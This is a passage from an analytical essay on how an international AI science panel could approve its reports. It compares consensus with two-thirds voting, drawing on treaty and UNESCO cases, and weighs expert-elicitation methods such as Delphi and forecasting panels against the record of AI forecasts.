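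The effort needed to reach agreement rises steeply close to unanimity because of holdouts. If a proposal needs only some of the members and one of them demands too much, the others can seek another member's support instead. Under unanimity no member can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. Lowering the threshold from 40 states to 27 could therefore reduce that effort by much more than a third.

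Bargaining over an AI report does more harm the longer it takes, because the text goes out of date while governments argue. This favours a lower threshold. Buchanan and Tullock also thought that people would insist on near-unanimity mainly for decisions that could take away their property or other rights, and a scientific report does not do that.

But governments don't always see a report as harmless. In 2014 they removed emissions figures from an IPCC summary because some of them feared the summary would be used in treaty negotiations. The more a report commits the governments that approve it, the more a government can lose from a sentence it opposes, and the more reason it has to want a veto. This is a problem for supporters of government approval, because governments will be reluctant to let others outvote them if approval is binding, but the vote achieves less if it isn't.

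The theory also assumes that members don't know in advance who will end up in the minority. The United States and China can make a good guess, because many findings about advanced AI will concern their companies, so they would rationally want a higher threshold than, say, Uruguay would.

Letting one person decide would be the best rule if only the time and effort of bargaining mattered, according to Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book. The International AI Safety Report comes close to this, since its chair has the final word. The drawback is the burden on everyone who disagrees with that person.

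### A worked example

Suppose each party accepts a given sentence with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* parties then accept it with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* = 0.99, that probability is about 14% for all 193 UN members and about 67% for a 40-member expert panel.

For a two-thirds vote among 40, at least 27 have to accept. The table shows how the rules compare as agreement weakens.

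| Chance that each party accepts | All 193 accept | All 40 accept | At least 27 of 40 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 0.005% | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | Almost never | 1.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 70% | Almost never | Almost never | 70% |

Consensus is very sensitive to small amounts of disagreement, while a two-thirds vote becomes uncertain only when nearly a third of the parties object.

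The example is badly wrong about real governments, though. Taken literally, it implies that 193 governments would approve a ten-sentence summary about four times in a billion attempts. Yet the IPCC's 195 governments regularly approve summaries with hundreds of sentences.

They manage this mainly by bargaining over the wording, and many governments stay silent. If only the 30 or so governments that do most of the talking at the IPCC could object, the chance of acceptance in the example would rise from 14% to 74%. If the 193 governments acted as ten blocs, the chance would be 90%.

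Blocs make consensus easier but can make a two-thirds vote harder. In the example, 14 of 40 states almost never object to the same sentence by chance, but 14 allied states could easily agree on a position the evening before. The main group of developing countries has 134 members, enough to win or block any two-thirds vote among all 193 governments if they voted together.

### A treaty that votes on science

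The prospect of a vote also changes how governments bargain, as they have found under the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty that bans or restricts long-lasting toxic chemicals. The treaty's text, on the UN website InforMEA, requires a review committee of government-designated experts to try to reach consensus on its recommendations, but lets it adopt them by a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Governments then decide whether to list a chemical. They must also seek consensus first, but can decide by a three-quarters vote. A country that is outvoted can generally opt out of the listing within a year.

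The committee has 31 members. It checks whether each chemical meets the treaty's criteria, writes a profile of its risks and then evaluates possible controls. It voted on endosulfan, a pesticide that India produced in large quantities, at all three stages.

Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010) describes the last of these votes. India's member wanted the committee to stop work on endosulfan until it had dealt with India's objections. Four members who had preferred stricter or looser controls instead backed a ban with exemptions. Costa Rica's member then asked for a vote. The committee voted 17 to 2 to hold one, with the rest abstaining, and adopted the evaluation by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions.

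Governments took up the recommendation in April 2011. India began pressing for consensus because it feared being isolated in a vote, according to Down To Earth's *Endosulfan banned, conditionally*. The campaign group PAN North America, which had expected India to force a vote, thought exemptions were needed to win India's agreement. The group also doubted that the other governments would have dared to vote, given their deep reluctance. The possibility of a vote seems to have helped produce an agreement, but India still got concessions.

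Four years later, India alone opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and complained of "infirmities" in the committee's report. This time governments voted, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–15 May 2015* (2015) gives the result as 90 to 2, with eight abstentions. China called consensus a fundamental principle and warned against making votes a habit. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate had voted "with a measure of sadness", but thought a dissenting country should give adequate reasons.

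By September 2024 governments had listed all 22 pollutants that the committee had recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The only votes it mentions in the committee's history are those on endosulfan, which went from its first vote to a recommendation in two years. But the right to vote doesn't prevent delay if members don't use it. The committee began drafting a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, at its second meeting, in 2006. Members disagreed about the risk and repeatedly put off the decision, and they did not recommend a listing until the twelfth meeting.

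A newer case allows a rough comparison with the Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, under which governments can list a chemical only by consensus. In 2025 governments listed the pesticide chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention but could not agree to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The voting rule may not explain the difference, because governments at the Rotterdam meeting also failed to list other substances that existing treaties already covered. PAN North America's *PAN International at Stockholm* criticizes governments for raising the number of exempted uses in the Stockholm listing from the seven that the experts had recommended to 22, without asking the experts to review the additions.

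The Stockholm committee has an easier task than an AI panel would. It decides whether one chemical meets criteria already in the treaty, and it can spend years on the decision. It also votes on a whole document after a smaller group has settled the wording. Morse and colleagues would let the council vote separately on an unlimited number of amendments, so their approval meeting might take nearly as long as a line-by-line session. A vote on each chapter would be quicker.

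### Voting out a true finding

Under a two-thirds rule, a few hostile governments cannot block a finding, but 27 can. Unlike IPCC authors, the experts in the Oxford plan have no right to refuse a change that contradicts the evidence, so a large majority of governments could insert a false sentence.

Governments do overrule experts when they have the power. In *Measuring Divergence*, Patry and Jiang (2025) studied UNESCO's World Heritage Committee, on which 21 states decide which sites to list after expert bodies have assessed them. They scored the committee only on sites that the experts had not recommended for listing, from 0% if it listed them all to 100% if it followed all the advice. The score fell from around 60% in the mid-2000s to around 25% in recent years. In 2010 the committee listed nine of 16 such sites.

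The World Heritage Committee makes most of its decisions by consensus, so avoiding votes does not protect expert advice. Patry and Jiang cite research showing that members commonly trade support for one another's sites. States on an AI council would have less to trade, because a state gains less from a sentence about cyberattacks than from a listed site. But one state could still help delete a paragraph about another's surveillance technology in return for a similar favour.

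The Oxford plan partly guards against this, because the working groups' reports would already be public, so readers could see what the council had changed. It would be safer to give the experts a right of refusal, or to print their original sentence beside any amendment.

### Whether outvoted powers would leave

Countries that lose votes on technical questions often stay in the body that outvoted them. In 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, set limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean. The vote was 69 to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. Under a two-thirds rule the proposal would have needed 91 votes and failed. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that EU ministers deplored the result and stressed that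 the EU banned such drugs. The EU still remained in Codex, which voted on limits for another growth promoter in 2023, according to FAO's *46th session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission adopts new standards* (2023). India also stayed in the Stockholm Convention and still had a member on its review committee in 2024.

These countries could lose the vote without serious harm, because the EU kept its ban and the Stockholm Convention lets a country opt out. A dissenting footnote would similarly let a government reject a finding without leaving the AI panel. However, neither example shows how the United States, which attends Stockholm meetings only as an observer, would react to losing a vote about its own leading industry.

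Morse and colleagues recommend a norm of electing the leading AI countries to the council, because leaving them out would damage the panel's credibility. Even with seats, the United States and China would have only two of 40 votes, so the other 38 members could approve a report that both rejected.

How much this would matter depends on what the report is for. Few governments other than these two can compel the leading developers to share test results or change how they train models. If the report is meant to help bring about limits on the most advanced AI, the approval of 38 other states would not make up for the loss of theirs. But a labour ministry in Chile can act on findings about AI in hiring, and a hospital regulator in Ghana can act on findings about AI in diagnosis, whether or not the United States and China approve the report.

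The council could require the support of the main host states as well as two thirds of all members. But with only two such states, this would probably give each a veto over findings about its own companies, which seems worse than losing their consent. The United States has also left or opposed AI assessments in which nobody could outvote it on the text, so a veto might not have kept it involved.

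### When everyone adds a footnote

Any state on the council could add footnotes to the annual report, and the plan sets no limit on their number or length. If one government objected to a paragraph on military hacking, its rivals might feel obliged to reply. Forty states could soon fill the bottom of each page with national positions that have little to do with the evidence. Adding a footnote would also embarrass a government less once many others had done so.

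The panel could require each footnote to identify a specific finding, give a reason and cite evidence, all within a word limit. It should agree on the limit in advance. The Stockholm committee printed a shortened version of India's dissent on endosulfan in one year's report, and the next year India asked it to circulate the full text.

### What the UN left out

The UN did not adopt this scheme, but the UN AI Panel's leaders could still use the parts that apply to experts, such as letting a small group release an urgent draft under its own name. Giving governments a vote on the annual report would probably require a new resolution.

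## Reporting the range of expert opinion instead of negotiating one view

Whether or not governments get a vote, the experts who write an AI assessment will disagree with one another. They can negotiate wording that none of them objects to, as the UN AI Panel does, or publish the range of their estimates with the reasons behind them.

### The case for consensus

The most detailed argument for consensus among AI researchers is *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, with over 16,000 in-person attendees in 2024. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University defines scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time. This is a higher standard than requiring that no author object to a text. Bommasani thinks that the International AI Safety Report summarises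 evidence well, but that nobody has a process for reaching agreement based on that evidence.

Under the proposal, a standing working group would hold discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special paper track would include surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of conflicting evidence. The organisers would also hold debates on contested questions and survey researchers before and after the conference.

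Bommasani picks questions that depend on technical expertise, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to require and how a law should decide which models it covers. For the second, President Biden's executive order on AI used the amount of computation that went into training a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and some would combine them with other measures.

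One objection to seeking consensus is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. Researchers who disagree can still agree on needs such as better measurement, and on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, people who disagree about the danger of openly released models largely accept that the question is how much risk a release adds to what already exists.

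The examples of measurement and added risk are convincing evidence that researchers can agree on methods, but not that they can agree on how dangerous AI is. The comparison with climate science is weaker, because climate scientists had decades to reach agreement and their older findings mostly stayed valid during that time.

In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) describe consensus as the endpoint of a process in which scientists repeat studies, compare methods and combine disciplines. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who described how a science moves from competing theories to a shared framework, which later enters a crisis and gives way to a new one. On their reading, an innovation can become established only after scientists agree on what it is and how people can use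 it. Until then, they expect governments to keep scrapping AI policies and starting over.

For fast-moving technologies, they favour annual reports and suggest adding narrower evaluations. They credit the International AI Safety Report with pioneering "rapid consensus sprints". They do not directly answer the objection that AI researchers are too divided, but they point out that claims as basic as the circulation of the blood were once deeply uncertain. While such uncertainty remains, a panel should identify where it calls for precaution or more research.

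But their own account of Kuhn makes a quick consensus look unlikely. They say scientists do not yet agree on what AI really is or what impact it can have, which resembles Kuhn's early stage of competing theories. In their example of genetically modified crops, scientists needed decades of studies to agree that approved crops were no riskier to health than conventional ones. A sprint is too short to produce that much evidence, even if it produces an agreed text.

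Agreement among authors may not persuade governments either. Velasco and colleagues cite a 2005–2008 international assessment of agriculture, which involved over 400 experts and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected it.

### What the IPCC left out of its sea-level range

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known case against consensus. Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, and three other researchers argued that governments by then needed a full account of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Their main example was sea-level rise, and Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reproduces that passage.

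The IPCC's 2007 summary on physical science gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea level rise by 2100. The models behind it covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers outside the polar regions, and the slow response of ice sheets. They left out the rapid flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica into the sea, which had already affected sea levels over the previous 15 years. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. The previous assessment's summary had estimated its possible long-term contribution, but the 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica.

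The top of the range for 2100 was also lower than in the previous assessment, even though new observations had shown how poor the ice-sheet models were. A reader could easily conclude that the danger had shrunk.

The summary did warn that faster ice flow could add to the rise, but said of the processes involved that "there is no consensus on their magnitude" (quoted by RealClimate, 2007, a climate science website). That statement is accurate, but it gives an engineer designing a sea wall much less to work with than a figure of 59 cm. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), in *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, that reporters and officials took the numerical range as the full story. He thought people seeking consensus tend to leave out whatever they disagree about, which may be where the biggest changes are.

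The letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (January 2008) accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The lack of a usable ice-sheet model would explain much of the omission by itself. But the IPCC could have asked ice specialists for their own probability estimates, as Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended.

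Researchers have no good models of AI's worst outcomes either. Bommasani accepts that a focus on consensus may downplay extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most about these risks. The UN AI Panel's first report, for instance, gave no probability for loss of control.

### Pressure to conform

Scientists may also hold back before any negotiation starts. The climate scientist James Hansen called this the "John Mercer effect", after a researcher who warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. According to Hansen (2007), scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed more authoritative to their colleagues, and those who preached caution were better at winning research money. This was Hansen's impression, and he did not measure the effect.

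The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, made a similar complaint from the opposite political direction. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written after the Bletchley summit, repeats criticisms that the IPCC suffers from groupthink, marginalises sceptics and exaggerates the dangers of climate change. The group also feared that an IPCC for AI might end up approving models before companies could sell them, so it had reasons for opposing the idea that were unrelated to how scientists reach agreement.

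Hansen thought conformity made scientists understate the danger, while the institute thought it made them overstate it. An assessment does not have to settle that disagreement if it publishes its experts' lowest and highest estimates.

### Anonymous structured elicitation

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical judgements in a controlled way. In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions separately and give reasons. An organiser shows everyone the answers and arguments without names, and the experts can then revise their answers over one or more further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague. The further rounds also remove disagreements that arose only because people understood a question differently.

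*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at five levels of severity within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

If organisations carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With practical safeguards in place, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24. A negotiated summary might well have omitted these numbers or replaced them with "cannot be ruled out".

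A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion count as the same level, although most people would find the deaths far worse. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their figures as expert beliefs, not measured frequencies. Their 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the 21.5% shows how precisely they estimated the panel's average, and individual experts can differ by much more.

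Delphi studies usually aim to bring experts closer together, which could recreate some of the pressure to conform. The IDEA protocol, a modified version, drops that aim. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes its steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the same background material and makes a first estimate alone.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements.
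3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates and show the experts the result.

Experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, which reduces overconfidence.

Detailed questions make the work slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used the protocol with nine cybersecurity experts. A single model of ransomware attacks could require 50 estimates from each expert, and the process can take weeks or months. The study by Saeri and colleagues came out about half a year after the experts answered.

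*Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes replacing the experts and the organiser with language models that play different specialists. This would be much faster. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. Their performance on unusual questions is less clear. Simulated experts that all run on the same model may also share its mistakes.

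### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It asks the panel for new forecasts every month and will later repeat some of the questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

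The organisers specify in advance how they will decide the answer to each question. On many questions, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate to express their uncertainty. Payments depend partly on accuracy, under rules that pay panelists most, on average, when they state what they believe. Panelists also explain their reasoning.

| Question | Median expert | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | 60% chance | A quarter of experts said over 81%, a quarter under 30% |
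| What will AI score on FrontierMath by 2030? | 75% | 23% of experts expected at least 90% |
| What share of US work hours will generative AI assist by 2030? | 18% | The median expert saw a 75% chance of at least 9% |
| When will most panelists agree that AI can do nearly all desk work better than nearly all professionals, at a reasonable cost? | 2050, if it happens this century | The median expert saw a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

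The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the others from Murphy and colleagues.

The first two rows show disagreement between experts, and the last two show how unsure a typical expert is. Murphy and colleagues combined both kinds of variation into one distribution per question and found that each accounted for about half of the total. An assessment should report them separately because they call for different responses. It makes sense to examine experts' arguments when they are confident but contradict one another, and to collect more evidence when each of them is unsure.

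A published distribution also preserves detail that is lost in a word such as "likely". The IPCC's likelihood terms correspond to probabilities, but authors have to agree on a term, and readers don't see who would have chosen a different one.

Surveys have their own weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists how questions are framed, how respondents are selected, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. LEAP is exposed to all three. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on its lists had completed a survey, although reweighting the answers to match the full group did not change the main results. For the question about work hours, the organisers showed panelists a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the source for that figure implied about 4%.

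### How a median can hide two camps

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. Suppose a panel estimates the chance that AI will cause a particular disaster within ten years.

| Panel | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten experts say 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | Five say 2%, five say 38% | 20% | 20% |
| B, plus one optimist | Six say 2%, five say 38% | 2% | 18% |
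| B, plus one pessimist | Five say 2%, six say 38% | 38% | 22% |

Panels A and B have the same median and mean, but nobody on panel B believes the answer is 20%. Adding one expert to panel B can move its median from 20% to 2% or 38%. A chart of all the answers would show the two camps.

The median can also hide one expert's warning. If nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%. Neither is obviously correct, since the tenth expert may know something the others don't or may be wrong. Readers therefore need to see that expert's reasons.

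### Signed minority statements

A signed statement gives those reasons and lets readers consider who is making the argument. A useful one should identify the disputed finding, give the dissenter's own estimate and say what evidence would change it. The notes that Ireland's nominee added to the interim International AI Safety Report did none of this. Signing also brings back the social pressure that anonymous elicitation removes. An assessment could therefore collect everyone's estimates anonymously first, then invite anyone whose estimate is far from the middle to explain it.

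Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested going further, with short reports on particular dangers written by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". For AI, two teams could work from the same test results, one arguing that a new model makes a biological attack much easier and the other that it does not. This would be hard to staff in a field with few independent specialists, but governments would need it only for a few major disputes.

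Peck asked Oppenheimer whether so much contested material would confuse readers, and whether climate sceptics would exploit it. Oppenheimer expected sceptics to exploit it but thought policymakers could handle the detail. Governments that dislike regulation could likewise quote only the lowest estimate of an AI risk. However, they can already exploit vague wording, and a published distribution at least lets others check how many experts share that estimate.

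### The record of AI forecasts

These methods report expert opinion faithfully, but the experts may be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% the same month, and about three quarters of LEAP's experts had expected a lower score even in 2030.

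The panel's frequent surveys did not fully solve the problem. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and they are not independent tests, because one trend that is faster than expected can make dozens of them too low. Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in its 2025 survey was about right on test scores but too low on revenue. A few forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their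 scenario, and later revised this to 75%.

Still, most of the errors in capability forecasts were underestimates, and earlier forecasts had erred in the same way. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups had underestimated AI progress.

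### Why a range does not cure a shared error

Each expert's error has two parts, one shared with the other experts and one individual. If the true value is *T*, expert *i* answers

*T* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the shared error and *e*ᵢ is the individual one. Averaging many answers makes the individual errors cancel out, but leaves *b* untouched.

Suppose AI will score 90% on a test, but the experts all rely on an outdated trend that makes their answers 40 points too low on average. Their answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of four experts' answers typically lands within about 10 points of 50%, and the average of 400 lands within about one point, so the larger panel's estimate is more precise but still about 40 points too low. Publishing the range helps only a little, because the middle half of the answers runs from about 37% to 63%, and only about one expert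 in 44 would say 90% or more.

A survey of experts can miss a change that most of them don't expect, and something like this happened with AI. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Agreement across professions didn't prevent the error, since LEAP found no systematic differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. In an older example, most researchers had discounted the chemical reactions that caused the ozone hole, so a survey of them in 1984 would probably have missed it too.

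Author consensus would not have corrected the error, because the authors would have come from the same community. It might also have excluded the forecasts that proved most accurate. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted the rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A panel seeking agreement would probably have left it out, whereas a published distribution or a signed statement could have included it.

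An assessment can reduce the damage by printing experts' past forecasts next to the outcomes, and by surveying them again as soon as an important forecast fails. It can also show what would happen if recent trends continued, even if most experts doubt that they will. LEAP plans to test whether people who forecast the near future well have different views about the long run. Their record deserves some weight, but those who did well in 2026 because they expected rapid progress could do badly if progress slows.
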